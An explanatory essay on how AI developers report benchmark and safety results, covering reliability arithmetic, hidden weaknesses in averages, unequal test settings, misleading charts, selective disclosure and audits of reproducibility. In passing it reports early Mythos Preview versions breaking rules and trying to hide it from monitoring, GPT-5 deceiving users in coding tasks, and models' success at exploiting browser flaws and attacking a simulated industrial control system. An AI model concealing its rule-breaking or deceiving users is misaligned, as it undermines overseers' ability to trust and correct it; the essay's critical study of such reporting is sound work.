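If a model has a 50% chance of success on each of eight attempts, it succeeds at least once 99.6% of the time and all eight times 0.4% of the time. A developer could accurately report either number for the same model.

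Real results are usually less extreme, because some tasks are much easier for models than others. Readers therefore can't work out a model's reliability from its average score alone. They need the results of repeated attempts at each task.

Small failure rates also add up:

| Failure rate per attempt | Chance of at least one failure in 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| 1% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 1% |

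The first row of the table shows why "99% reliable" may not be good enough for a company that has a model carry out 100 steps without supervision. A model that notices and corrects its own mistakes would do better than the table suggests. The same calculation applies to safeguards that stop 99% of attacks, but attackers who learn from each failure would get through more often than the calculation predicts.

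The number of attempts can matter a lot. In one test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, models have to attack a simulated industrial control system. According to results Anthropic published in June 2026, Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model the institute tested had succeeded. A report could accurately say either that Mythos Preview can carry out the attack or that it usually fails.

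If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts at a task, its estimated success rate is 30%. At that rate, an attacker using it for five independent attempts would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. But ten attempts are too few to measure the rate well. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%, so the chance of at least one success in five attempts could be anywhere from 29% to more than 99%. Readers can calculate this range if the report says "3 of 10", but not if it says only "solved" or "30%".

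### Rare categories

Suppose a model responds safely to 99.9% of ordinary requests but only 90% of requests in a dangerous category that makes up 0.1% of its traffic. Its overall score is:

0.999 × 99.9% + 0.001 × 90% = 99.89%

The dangerous category lowers the score by about a hundredth of a percentage point. Even if the model failed every request in that category, it would still score 99.80%. Testing more ordinary traffic helps little. A random sample of 10,000 requests would include about ten from the dangerous category, and the model would fail about one of them. To measure the problem, testers have to collect many requests from that category and report the result separately.

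A total can hide small groups even when the sampling is deliberate. Anthropic's 97.09% score for Mythos 5 combines requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages, or 112 combinations. If each combination had the same number of requests, a fall from 97% to 75% in one of them would lower the total by only 0.2 points, the published margin of error. Anthropic also discusses child safety, mental health and elections separately in the same system card, which gives readers more chance to spot a weakness in those areas.

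A behavior can also look rare because the model seldom has a chance to do it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes cases in which early versions broke a rule and then tried to hide it. The company's automated monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million sessions with its coding tool, and none by the final version. If only one session in 10,000 gave a model something to hide, an overall rate of one in a million would mean a cover-up in 1% of the sessions where there was something to hide. Anthropic cautions that the rate may be higher when it is more obvious to the model that a cover-up is possible.

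### The Mythos Preview browser test

A high total can also come from a small number of items. In the same system card, Anthropic reports testing whether its models could turn known flaws in Firefox 147 into working attacks. Each model received 50 groups of crashes and had five attempts starting from each group, for 250 in total. Mozilla, Firefox's developer, had since fixed all the flaws that caused these crashes. The test left out some of the browser's normal defenses.

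Mythos Preview fully succeeded in 72.4% of its attempts, but almost every success relied on the same two bugs, even when the model had started from a different group. When Anthropic removed those bugs and reran the test, the full success rate fell to 4.4%.

Both percentages appear in charts in the system card. *Firefox 147*, an unofficial page about the test, puts the results into tables, from which *Firefox 147* gives these figures:

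| Model | Full success, all bugs | Full success, two bugs removed | At least partial success, all bugs | At least partial success, two bugs removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 72.4% | 4.4% | 84.0% | 85.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.8% | about 0% | 15.2% | 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 0% | 0.8% | 4.4% | 12.0% |

A separate count confirms the 72.4%. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's technical post on launch day, reports 181 full successes, which is 72.4% of 250. The 4.4% would be 11 out of 250.

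Anthropic explained the two bugs clearly in the system card, but about a fifth of the way through its more than 240 pages. The explanation is between the two charts, which are on consecutive pages. Neither percentage appears in the abstract or the introduction. The launch-day post was less balanced. In its opening section, Carlini and colleagues compare the 181 successes with two for Opus 4.6 in an earlier experiment with several hundred attempts. Neither that paragraph nor its footnote mentions that nearly all of the successes came from two bugs, though the footnote does disclose the missing browser defenses.

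The 72.4% figure is a fair measure of how reliably Mythos Preview could exploit this version of the browser, because an attacker needs only one usable bug and part of the task was to find the most promising ones. The 4.4% figure is better evidence of how the model would do against a version without such easily exploited bugs. But 4.4% can also mislead, because it leaves out partial successes. Without the two bugs, partial successes mostly replaced full ones, so the share of attempts with at least partial success barely changed. If a partial success counts as half, as in Anthropic's grading, the average score falls from 78% to 45%.

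The comparison with Opus 4.6 depends just as much on which figure is reported. Mythos Preview had about 90 times as many full successes, but it used four different bugs to Opus 4.6's one. When the two bugs were removed, Sonnet 4.6 overtook Opus 4.6. Anthropic suspects that Sonnet had been spending its effort on those two bugs, which it could recognize as promising but not exploit, and that it explored the others more thoroughly after they were removed.

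Readers could not have seen any of this from the usual margin of error. For 181 successes in 250 attempts, it is about 5.5 points either way, but removing two bugs lowered the result by 68 points. The formula treats the 250 attempts as independent. It estimates how much the score would change if the same model tried the same bugs again, not how well the model would do on new ones.

Later system cards make the trend harder to interpret because their sections on the test don't give results without the two bugs. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5 had fully succeeded in 88.4% of attempts, against 70.8% for Mythos Preview in a new run. It reported 98.0% for Mythos 5.1. The newer models may be able to exploit many more flaws, or they may exploit the same two more consistently. Publishing the number of successes for each bug would show which is true.

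Partial credit affects the newer results as well. Opus 5 was 36 points behind Mythos 5 on full successes (52.4% against 88.4%) but only about 3 points behind when partial successes were included (87.2% against 90.0%). If partial successes earned half credit, the gap would be about 19 points. Anthropic gives both rates in the text, so readers can see that the two models differ mainly in how often they finish an attack.

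The same card reports that Mythos 5.1 achieved full success on ExploitBench in 222 of 410 runs, with ten runs for each of 41 flaws. This total could also hide a concentration, because the successes could have come from as few as 23 flaws or from all 41. In half of the runs, the testing software urged the model to keep going if it stopped early. Anthropic separates the runs with and without this urging for one measure of partial progress, but combines them in the total of 222.

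### When an average is fair

Readers do need summaries, because few customers have time to read the hundreds of thousands of words in the system cards that Campsie and colleagues collected, and someone choosing between two models has to pick one. A developer that commits to a fixed average in advance also has less freedom to promote whichever benchmark turned out best.

Shared scores have helped researchers as well. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes how a neural network's clear win on ImageNet, an image recognition benchmark, helped start the deep learning boom in 2012. Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote the rankings study above, told the magazine that benchmarks were "the mistake that made machine learning".

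Averaging also reduces noise. If n test scores each have random errors with a standard deviation of σ, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the error of their average has a standard deviation of:

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If 25 tests each have a standard error of 4 points and their errors are unrelated, the standard error of their average is 0.8 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because the same faulty scaffold ran every test, it is 2.9 points, and adding more tests with the same correlation could not bring it below 2.8.

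An average is safest when one model leads in every category. That model will lead under any weights, as long as both models are scored with the same ones, and the average hides only the details. When each model leads in some categories, the average is fair if both were tested on the same tasks under the same conditions, the weights resemble the reader's use, and removing a few items would not change the conclusion. Categories in which a single failure could do serious harm need their own scores, whatever the average is.

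By this standard, a model's mean score on 100 varied bugs is a reasonable guide for a company that wants it to fix the same kinds of bugs. But Claude Haiku 5.5's overall prompt-injection rate is a poor guide for a company that wants the model to operate a computer.

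## How do comparisons and omissions shape what readers conclude?

Few readers know whether 75% on a coding benchmark is a good score, so they judge it by whatever the developer reports beside it, usually the score of a rival's model or an older one. A developer can therefore make a model look better without changing its score, by choosing a weaker model for comparison or by putting an important caveat where few people will read it.

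### Unequal test settings

A developer's engineers know how to get the best out of their own model. For a rival's model, they may copy a published score or run the test themselves with less practice. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing only one part of the setup, the scaffold, moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Two runs of a 500-problem test would rarely differ by more than about 6 points by chance.

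The company that hosts a model can affect its score even more. Many hosts can offer the same open-weight model, and Epoch AI tested the Chinese model GLM-4.6 through 15 of them on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. The model scored around 80% through two hosts and below 40% through two others, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. Some hosts returned error messages or cut answers short, and Epoch AI counted errors as failures in this experiment. A developer that tested GLM-4.6 through one of the worst hosts could accurately report a score half as high as users of the best hosts would get.

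Small disadvantages also compound. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic tests of AI, illustrates this with nine aspects of how researchers choose and run a model. If each one alone reduces the model's measured ability to 95% of its potential, all nine together reduce it to 63% (0.95⁹). At 90% each, they reduce it to 39%. The calculation assumes that the nine aspects act independently, which may not be true.

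OpenAI's 2024 launch post for GPT-4o is a mild example of unequal settings. It reported a score of 88.7% for GPT-4o on MMLU, a set of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan points out in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024) that GPT-4o had reasoned step by step before answering, while the other models in the comparison had not. Under the same conditions as the others, GPT-4o scored 87.2%, which reduces its lead over Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus (86.8%) from 1.9 points to 0.4. OpenAI mentioned the step-by-step method in a caption, but Chan says it obscured that the other models had not used it.

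### The Grok 3 dispute

In February 2025, unequal test settings changed which model came first. *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), the launch post from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, gives Grok 3 a score of 93.3% on that year's AIME, a mathematics contest for American high school students. The post labels this score "cons@64" ("consensus at 64"), which means that the model answers each problem 64 times and only its most common answer is scored.

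Consensus can raise a score a lot. Suppose a model finds the right answer to a problem in 40% of its attempts and spreads its mistakes over many different answers. With one attempt, it will probably fail, but with 64 attempts, the right answer will almost always be the most common. Consensus doesn't help if the model keeps making the same mistake.

Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* gives both kinds of score for the Grok models, along with the single-attempt score of OpenAI's o3-mini at its high effort setting:

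| Model | One attempt | Consensus of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini (high) | 86.6% | Not given |

An OpenAI employee objected on X that xAI had compared consensus scores for its Grok models with a single-attempt score for o3-mini. Grok 3 led o3-mini by 6.7 points in that comparison but trailed it by 9.3 points when each model had one attempt. xAI had also published its single-attempt scores, so a careful reader could have found the reversal.

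Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that the company had only copied OpenAI's approach. OpenAI had mixed the two measures in a chart, but it gave the 64 attempts to its older model, o1, and o3-mini still scored higher with one. Unequal settings strengthen a claim when they favor the losing model, because the winner would probably have led by more on equal terms, but the settings in xAI's comparison favored the winner.

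xAI's more recent practice looks better. *The table was honest* (2026), a blog post by Onyx Digital Intelligence, describes the launch table for Grok 4.6, in which xAI used the best self-reported or publicly available score for each rival. Competitors had the top score on seven of the ten benchmarks. The scores may still come from different setups, so small gaps between them mean little, but xAI's rule for choosing them favors its rivals.

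### Convenient baselines

A comparison can be out of date even when it uses the same settings for both models. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus in 2024, it compared the model with OpenAI's March 2023 scores for the original GPT-4. OpenAI had since replaced that version with GPT-4 Turbo, which outscored Opus on more than half of the benchmarks for which Chan found scores for both.

Chan thinks Anthropic's choice of figures was reasonable because they came from OpenAI's own launch post, and Anthropic noted in a footnote that Microsoft researchers had reported higher ones. He also found Opus slightly better than any GPT-4 model in his own use, so the table's conclusion was probably right, even though the table was poor evidence for it.

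The ratio between two scores depends on which score is treated as zero. On GPQA, where each question has four options, Opus scored 50.45% and the original GPT-4 scored 35.7%, so Opus got 1.4 times as many questions right. But random guessing would score about 25%. Opus was 25.45 points above that level and GPT-4 was 10.7 points above it, which makes Opus's result 2.4 times as large. Subtracting the guessing score is often sensible, but readers need to know whether the developer has done it.

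Developers can also choose how to express an improvement:

| Change in score | Points gained | Relative rise in score | Relative fall in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | 10 | 100% | 11% |
| 50% to 60% | 10 | 20% | 20% |
| 90% to 95% | 5 | 6% | 50% |

A developer that wants to impress can say that its model "doubled its score" when scores are low and "halved its errors" when scores are high. Both statements can be true, but readers can work out the change in other terms, such as percentage points, only if the developer also gives the two scores being compared.

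The relative figure is sometimes more useful. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's resistance to prompt injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. That is a gain of only 3.6 points, but it means that successful attacks fell by 94%, from 377 to 21 in every 10,000 attempts. A company that expects many attacks would care about that fall, and would also want to know that 21 in every 10,000 still succeeded.

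### Differences too small to measure

Launch posts often compare models whose scores differ by only a few points, which is too small a difference for a small test to measure. Suppose two models each score about 85% on a test of 200 questions. The standard error of each score is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 200), or 2.5 points. If the results are independent, the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, or 3.6 points. The scores must therefore differ by about 7 points (1.96 × 3.6) before a reader can tell the models apart at the 95% level.

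Checking whether the two confidence intervals overlap is too strict a test. Each score has a margin of 4.9 points, so the intervals overlap until the scores are 9.9 points apart, even though a difference of 7 is already statistically significant.

The 7-point figure treats the models as if they had taken different tests. If both answered the same 200 questions, a reader can do better by comparing them question by question. An unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores, so it has less effect on the difference between them. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't favor either one. The margin of error for the difference becomes:

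margin = 1.96 × √((d − D²) / n)

Here d is the share of questions that exactly one model gets right, D is the difference between the two scores and n is the number of questions. Suppose Model A gets 174 questions right (87%) and Model B gets 166 (83%). The 4-point difference may or may not be convincing, depending on how often they disagree:

| Only A right | Only B right | Margin of error | Is the 4-point lead larger than the margin? |
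|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 3.3 points | Yes |
| 24 | 16 | 6.2 points | No |
| 30 | 22 | 7.0 points | No |

The last row is close to what we would see if the two models' mistakes were unrelated. In practice, models tend to fail on the same hard questions, so the true margin is usually smaller than 7 points. Outsiders need both models' results on each question to calculate it, but a launch table contains only the two totals.

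Larger tests reduce the margin of error, but slowly. A test would need about 9,800 questions to distinguish two independent scores near 85% that differ by one point. Even MMLU, with 16,000 questions, is too small for some of the comparisons developers have made with it. Claude 3 Opus beat the original GPT-4 on it by 0.4 points, but the margin of error for the difference between two independent scores is about 0.7 points.

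Readers can also mistake noise for an effect of the test settings. Epoch AI ran gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on GPQA Diamond with different prompts and different amounts of randomness in its answers. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. Epoch AI warned that with only 198 questions, these differences were not statistically significant, and that scores varied within the same range even when it repeated the same setup. The Decoder reported the range without the warning and wrote that the results varied "depending on configuration". The 11- and 15-point effects of the scaffold are much better evidence that settings matter.

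### Charts and footnotes

Many people look at the bars in a chart before they read the numbers. OpenAI's launch video for GPT-5, in August 2025, included a chart of SWE-bench Verified scores whose bar heights did not match the numbers. FlowingData's *OpenAI botches the charts in GPT-5 introduction* (2025) points out that the bar for 69.1% was the same height as the bar for 30.8%, and that the bar for 52.8% was taller than both.

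GPT-5 scored 74.9%, about 1.08 times the 69.1% scored by o3, the model it had to beat. The chart drew o3's bar at the same height as the bar for 30.8%. If the 30.8% bar and GPT-5's were to scale, GPT-5's bar was about 2.4 times as tall as o3's. Every number on the chart was correct, but anyone who glanced at it would have thought that GPT-5 was far ahead.

A second chart had the opposite fault, with accurate bars but a wrong number. It showed how often the models deceived users in coding tasks, with 50% for GPT-5 and 47.4% for o3, yet o3's bar was about three times as tall. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess* reports that OpenAI later corrected GPT-5's figure to 16.5%, which fits the original bars. The error had made GPT-5 look worse.

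Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, blamed mistakes by tired staff working late and said the accompanying blog post and system card were accurate, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT*. OpenAI also apologized, as Tech.co reported in *OpenAI Apologizes for 'Mega Chart Screwup' from GPT-5 Launch*. The explanation is plausible, because an error that tripled the reported deception rate of OpenAI's own model is unlikely to have been deliberate. But PC Gamer noted that the original video was still on OpenAI's YouTube channel after the company corrected the charts on its website.

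When OpenAI corrected the coding chart, it added a note that it had left out 23 of the 500 problems. Some observers suspected that it had dropped them to stay ahead of Claude Opus 4.1, which had scored 74.5%. The 0.4-point lead was too small to mean much in any case, because the margin of error for the difference between two independent scores on tests of this size is about 5.5 points.

A chart can exaggerate a small lead even when its bars match its axis. If the axis starts at 74% instead of zero, the bar for 74.9% is 0.9 units tall and the bar for 74.5% is 0.5, so the first model looks almost twice as good. Starting at zero would make the bars almost identical, which accurately reflects a gap of 0.4 percentage points. For scores near 100%, a chart of error rates that starts at zero can show real differences without this distortion.

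A caveat in a caption or footnote helps only the people who read it. OpenAI mentioned GPT-4o's step-by-step prompting in a caption and the harness behind GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% in a footnote, which Techzine left out of its report. OpenAI can fairly say that it disclosed both facts, but disclosure doesn't ensure that readers understand. This is why consumer law considers an advertisement's net impression and why some industries have rules about how prominent a caveat must be.

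### Should readers treat silence as bad news?

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument that omissions should not fool anyone, now known as the unravelling argument. Suppose a developer has tested its model's reliability and received a score from 1 to 5, with each score equally likely. The developer can publish the true score or say nothing, and it wants readers to think as highly of the model as possible.

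If every developer stayed silent, readers would guess the average, 3. A developer with a 4 or a 5 would do better by publishing. Once readers expect this, they conclude that a silent developer has a 1, 2 or 3, and the process continues:

| Scores that developers still hide | Readers' best guess about a silent developer | Who would now do better by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | Developers with 4 or 5 |
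| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | Developers with 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | Developers with 2 |
| 1 | 1 | Nobody |

In the end, only developers with the worst score have no reason to publish, so readers know that any developer that stays silent scored worst. If this worked in practice, disclosure laws would be unnecessary.

The argument assumes that developers can't publish a false score and that publishing has no downside for them. It also requires readers to know that the developer has a score, notice that it is missing, and assume the worst. The first assumption is fairly realistic for public benchmarks, because other people can rerun them. The assumptions about readers are much weaker, because hundreds of benchmarks exist and readers don't expect a launch post to include them all.

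If readers can't tell whether a developer ran the test, even perfectly rational readers can't fully work out what its silence means. Suppose half of all developers never ran it. Those with a score of 3 or more will still publish, but readers can't distinguish a silent developer with a 1 or a 2 from one that never ran the test. The best guess about a silent developer is then about 2.6, so a developer with a 2 gains by staying silent. Real launch posts can create similar uncertainty. Chan noticed that OpenAI's post on GPT-4o included only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used for Claude 3. He wondered whether GPT-4o had done worse than Opus on the other four, but couldn't tell from the post.

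Trusting readers have a similar effect. Suppose every developer has run the test, but 60% of readers ignore silence and assume an average score of 3, while the other 40% reason correctly. Developers with a 1 or a 2 will stay silent. The careful readers will guess 1.5, the true average for silent developers, and the trusting readers will guess 3. The average guess is 2.4, so a developer with a 2 has no reason to publish.

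Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the argument in a laboratory with a similar game. A sender privately learned a whole number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or stay silent, but could not lie. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high.

The process did not lead to full disclosure. Senders revealed good numbers and withheld bad ones, and many receivers were not skeptical enough when a sender stayed silent. Senders' choices about what to hide depended closely on how they expected receivers to react. They hid bad numbers because they expected receivers to judge silence too generously, and their expectations were accurate on average.

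Jin and colleagues found this excess trust when receivers did not get repeated feedback. Readers of AI results also get little feedback of this kind. A customer who uses a model for a month will learn a lot about its quality but will seldom find out what score the developer left out, and so has little chance to learn what an omission usually means. A VoxEU summary of the experiment concludes that policymakers should help customers to "understand the sound of silence". For AI, one way to do this would be a standard list of tests that shows a blank for each one a developer did not report.

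Silence was probably easier to interpret in the experiment than it is in a launch post, because receivers knew that the sender had exactly one number and had chosen to hide it. But they had no journalists or competitors to help them. xAI's rivals, for example, had an obvious reason to point out the problem with its Grok 3 comparison, and an employee of one of them did.

### Misleading with true statements

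Developers more often publish true but misleading statements about a model than stay completely silent about it. Psychologists call misleading people with true statements paltering. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes it from lying and from failing to correct someone's mistaken belief.

In their main negotiation experiment, 80 students each played the owner of a piece of land. The land would be worth more than $60 million for commercial development but only $36 million to $44 million for housing. Each student negotiated face to face with a buyer, not knowing that the buyer worked for the researchers and planned to develop the land commercially. The students knew that the buyer's firm built housing, and the instructions prompted them to ask whether this project would be commercial.

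The buyer told some students the truth, lied to others, and misled the rest with true statements (paltering), such as "We have only ever developed residential property before."

| What the buyer did | Students who believed the land was for commercial use | Average lowest price they would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Told the truth | 92% | $53.6 million |
| Misled with true statements | 8% | $46.5 million |
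| Lied | 3% | $45.2 million |

The true but misleading statements cost the sellers about $7 million, and the results for paltering and lying did not differ significantly. Before they learned the buyer's real plan, students who had heard the misleading statements trusted the buyer about as much as those who had heard the truth. Afterward, they rated the buyer's honesty at 3.0 on a seven-point scale, compared with 6.0 for the truthful buyer and 2.3 for the liar.

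People are also more willing to palter than to lie. In another of the experiments, 550 people recruited online imagined selling a used car that had twice failed to start. They chose a reply to a buyer who asked about past problems. Some could admit the problem or claim that the car had never had any, and 55% chose the lie. Others could admit the problem or say, truthfully, that the car had just started with no problems in freezing weather. Of these, 71% chose to palter, even though it gave them a 60% chance of a sale, compared with 80% for the lie. Participants also considered paltering much more ethical than lying.

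Misleading comparisons of real scores could be more common than invented scores. One possible reason is that an employee who would never make up a number may feel comfortable putting a consensus score next to a single-attempt score, especially if the consensus score is labeled.

In a survey of 184 executives on a negotiation course, 52% said they paltered in at least some of their negotiations. This is one of the paper's less important findings, and it needs more caution because a co-author, Francesca Gino, later faced findings of research misconduct in other work, which she denies. Researchers who had worked with her set up Many Co-Authors, whose page *Living #49* covers this paper. Three of the other four authors say there that she helped collect the data for the executive survey but not for the other studies, and the fourth did not know.

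The land experiment is also an imperfect guide to AI. A negotiator has to respond to one person within minutes, while buyers of AI can compare several sources and run their own tests. But buyers have far more numbers to check than the students did, and the students went wrong even after asking the right question.

No published experiment appears to have shown people AI benchmark results in different forms and measured what they concluded. In the closest recent work, *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) tested whether people could identify which parts of a model's written reasoning had actually influenced its later steps. None of the 80 participants in the analysis got more than half of the questions right, and a technical education or frequent use of AI made no difference. This suggests that expertise may offer little protection against misinterpreting AI output.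 But a benchmark table is much simpler than a model's reasoning, so experts might interpret one considerably better, at least when the settings and margins of error are reported.

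## How accurate and complete are published capability results?

Audits that check many results at once are the better guide to how common misleading results are. The disputes over Llama 4 and Grok 3 can't show this, since they became well known because something looked wrong. The audits suggest that individual scores are often close to what other testers find, but that readers lack much of the information they need to compare and interpret them.

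### Do other testers get the same scores?

The most direct way to check a score is to run the test again. Epoch AI did this with GPQA Diamond, the set of 198 science questions, for one model from each of eight developers:

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference | Standard error of Epoch AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
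| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

A difference had to exceed 1.96 standard errors to be statistically significant. None exceeded 1.0, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare.

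The test could still have missed modest exaggeration. Grok 4's published score would have had to be 3.9 points too high for the difference to be statistically significant, and Claude Opus 4.1's 6.3 points too high. These margins are wide mainly because the benchmark is small. A question-by-question comparison could have detected smaller differences.

Six of the eight published scores were higher than Epoch AI's. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used one from an outside tester that Mistral had endorsed. Without that score, six of seven were higher, and the average difference across all seven was 1.1 points. If a published score were equally likely to be too high or too low, at least six of seven would be too high about 6% of the time, so this is weak evidence of a slight upward bias. The bias need not reflect dishonesty, because developers know how to get the best results from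 their own models.

The re-test is good evidence that the published scores on this benchmark were not greatly exaggerated. Scoring Grok 3 on the most common of its 64 answers to each question had raised its mathematics score by 16 points, and a gap of that size would have been obvious in the re-test. Even Llama 4 Maverick, the model at the center of the Chatbot Arena dispute, came within 2.8 points of its published score.

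But a multiple-choice test is unusually easy to repeat. On coding tests, where the scaffold alone can move a score by 11 to 15 points, two careful testers may get scores that differ much more. Re-running the same questions also can't detect contamination, because a model that has memorized the answers will score well both times.

### When testers disagree

A larger audit seems to contradict Epoch AI's finding. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) analyzed about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. They found 181 cases in which at least two organizations had scored the same model on the same benchmark with the same metric. In 94 of these cases (51.9%), the scores differed by more than 5% of the metric's range, or 5 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

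The researchers used this threshold for every benchmark, regardless of its size. On a small test, two honest scores for the same model can easily differ by more than 5 points. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, and two organizations each test it once, the chances are:

| Questions in the test | Chance that the two scores differ by more than 5 points |
|---|---|
| 30 (one year's AIME) | about 63% |
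| 198 (GPQA Diamond) | about 23% |
| 500 (SWE-bench Verified) | about 4% |
| 12,000 (MMLU-Pro) | almost zero |

These figures are upper limits because a model tends to get the same questions right each time, which brings repeated scores closer together. Nobody can tell how many of the 94 disagreements are noise without knowing which benchmarks they involve and how many times each organization ran the test.

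Some disagreements are too large to be noise. Three organizations' scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. Different settings probably explain most of that gap. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, an article on the database behind the audit, describes a similar case. Researchers found conflicting MMLU scores for one Llama model and, after a long investigation, concluded that the testers had used different software to run the benchmark.

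Other disagreements may come from the audit itself. Sources use different names for the same model or benchmark, so Reuel and colleagues wrote software to match them. When they checked samples of its output, it was correct for 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics and only 77.4% of benchmarks. If the software wrongly matches two different benchmarks, their scores can appear to disagree. In the paper's most dramatic example of a disagreement, one organization reported that "Llama 3.2" scored 20.9% on MMLU-Pro and another reported 61.8%. But Llama 3.2 is a family of models of very different sizes, and the paper doesn't say which one each organization tested.

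The paper also reports that scores diverged in only 7.2% of the roughly 900 model-benchmark pairs that had results from more than one party. Reuel and colleagues don't explain why this is so far below 51.9%. One possible reason is that most of these pairs had no two scores on the same metric, and the researchers counted them as not diverging. If so, 7.2% underestimates how often comparable scores disagree, while 51.9% describes a small group of cases that may not be typical.

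The results for MMLU-Pro are more informative because chance has little effect on such a large test. Each of 166 models had results from at least two organizations, and the scores differed by more than 5 points for only six models. If most of the 166 had comparable scores, serious disagreement was rare, as it was in Epoch AI's re-test. IBM Research also reports that when the database's creators re-ran tasks from HELM, the collection of language tests, most of their results matched the official ones.

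### Can readers compare models?

A correct score is of limited use if no rival model has been scored on the same benchmark. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) recorded every benchmark that 11 developers mentioned in the main announcements of 139 model releases in 2025. For 27 releases, the developer mentioned none. The other 112 featured 231 different benchmarks, of which 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements and 89 (38.5%) in only one release.

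The most popular benchmark, AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements analyzed, and the fifteenth most popular appeared in 16.0%. If developers chose benchmarks independently, two announcements picked at random would both include AIME 2025 about 22% of the time and the fifteenth benchmark about 3% of the time.

Developers of open models, whose weights can be downloaded, also favor different benchmarks from developers of closed models. LiveCodeBench, a programming test, was the most popular benchmark for open models but ranked fourteenth for closed ones. This makes it harder to compare the two kinds of model, as many companies do when choosing one.

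The 38.5% figure can itself mislead, because it gives a benchmark that appeared once the same weight as one that appeared dozens of times. The paper's breakdown implies that the 231 benchmarks appeared at least 680 times in total, so the 89 that appeared only once account for at most 13% of appearances. Most scores in these announcements were on benchmarks that also appeared in other releases, though not necessarily in those of the rival a customer wants to compare.

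A benchmark can also appear only once for innocent reasons. More than a quarter of the benchmarks came out in 2025, so other developers had little time to adopt them. The sample also includes models that produce images, audio or video, which need their own tests.

Developers had fully or partly created 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' results, and OpenAI accounted for ten of these. A company may build a benchmark because no good one exists, but it then controls both the test and which results to publish.

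Developers also described the same benchmark in different ways. Of the announcements that reported LiveCodeBench results, 53.7% presented it as a coding test. Others called it a test of reasoning, and xAI changed its label from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". A customer comparing two models' "reasoning" scores could be comparing a programming test with a set of science questions.

Developers kept using Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult academic questions, after researchers reported errors in it. In July 2025, the research organization FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the benchmark's text-only chemistry and biology questions. Baack and colleagues found that more than 60% of the benchmark's mentions in their sample came after FutureHouse's report. A developer can accurately report a score on the benchmark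 even though some of the official answers are wrong.

The researchers left out model cards because they wanted to study how developers present models to the general public, so some results missing from the announcements may have been in the cards. The researchers also couldn't see tests that developers ran but never published. Their study shows that announcements are hard to compare, but it can't determine whether developers were hiding bad results.

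Independent testing can fill some of the gaps. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in their collection had results from only one party, but that party was often an independent tester. Of the 213 results they collected for GPT-5, 186 came from third parties. Customers interested in a famous model can often find scores its developer did not select. But they have less choice with agent benchmarks, which test how well models use tools to carry out multistep tasks. The developer was the only source for about 15% of those results, compared with under 1% for safety benchmarks.

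### Can outsiders repeat the tests?

To repeat a test, an outsider needs to know its settings. Reuel and colleagues looked for two basic ones, the temperature (which controls how random a model's answers are) and the maximum answer length. For tests of agents, they also looked for the scaffold, the test plan and limits such as time or cost. At least one required setting was missing for 96.5% of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric.

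The collection had results from both the developer and a third party for 180 model-benchmark pairs. The third parties' entries included 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' entries included 0.0%.

The audit's average of exactly zero is more likely to reflect how people entered the data than a failure by every developer to publish settings. The entries come from a shared database that volunteers fill by hand or with conversion software, and IBM Research explains that contributors can leave fields blank. If a developer gives the temperature in a footnote and a volunteer copies only the score, the audit counts the temperature as missing.

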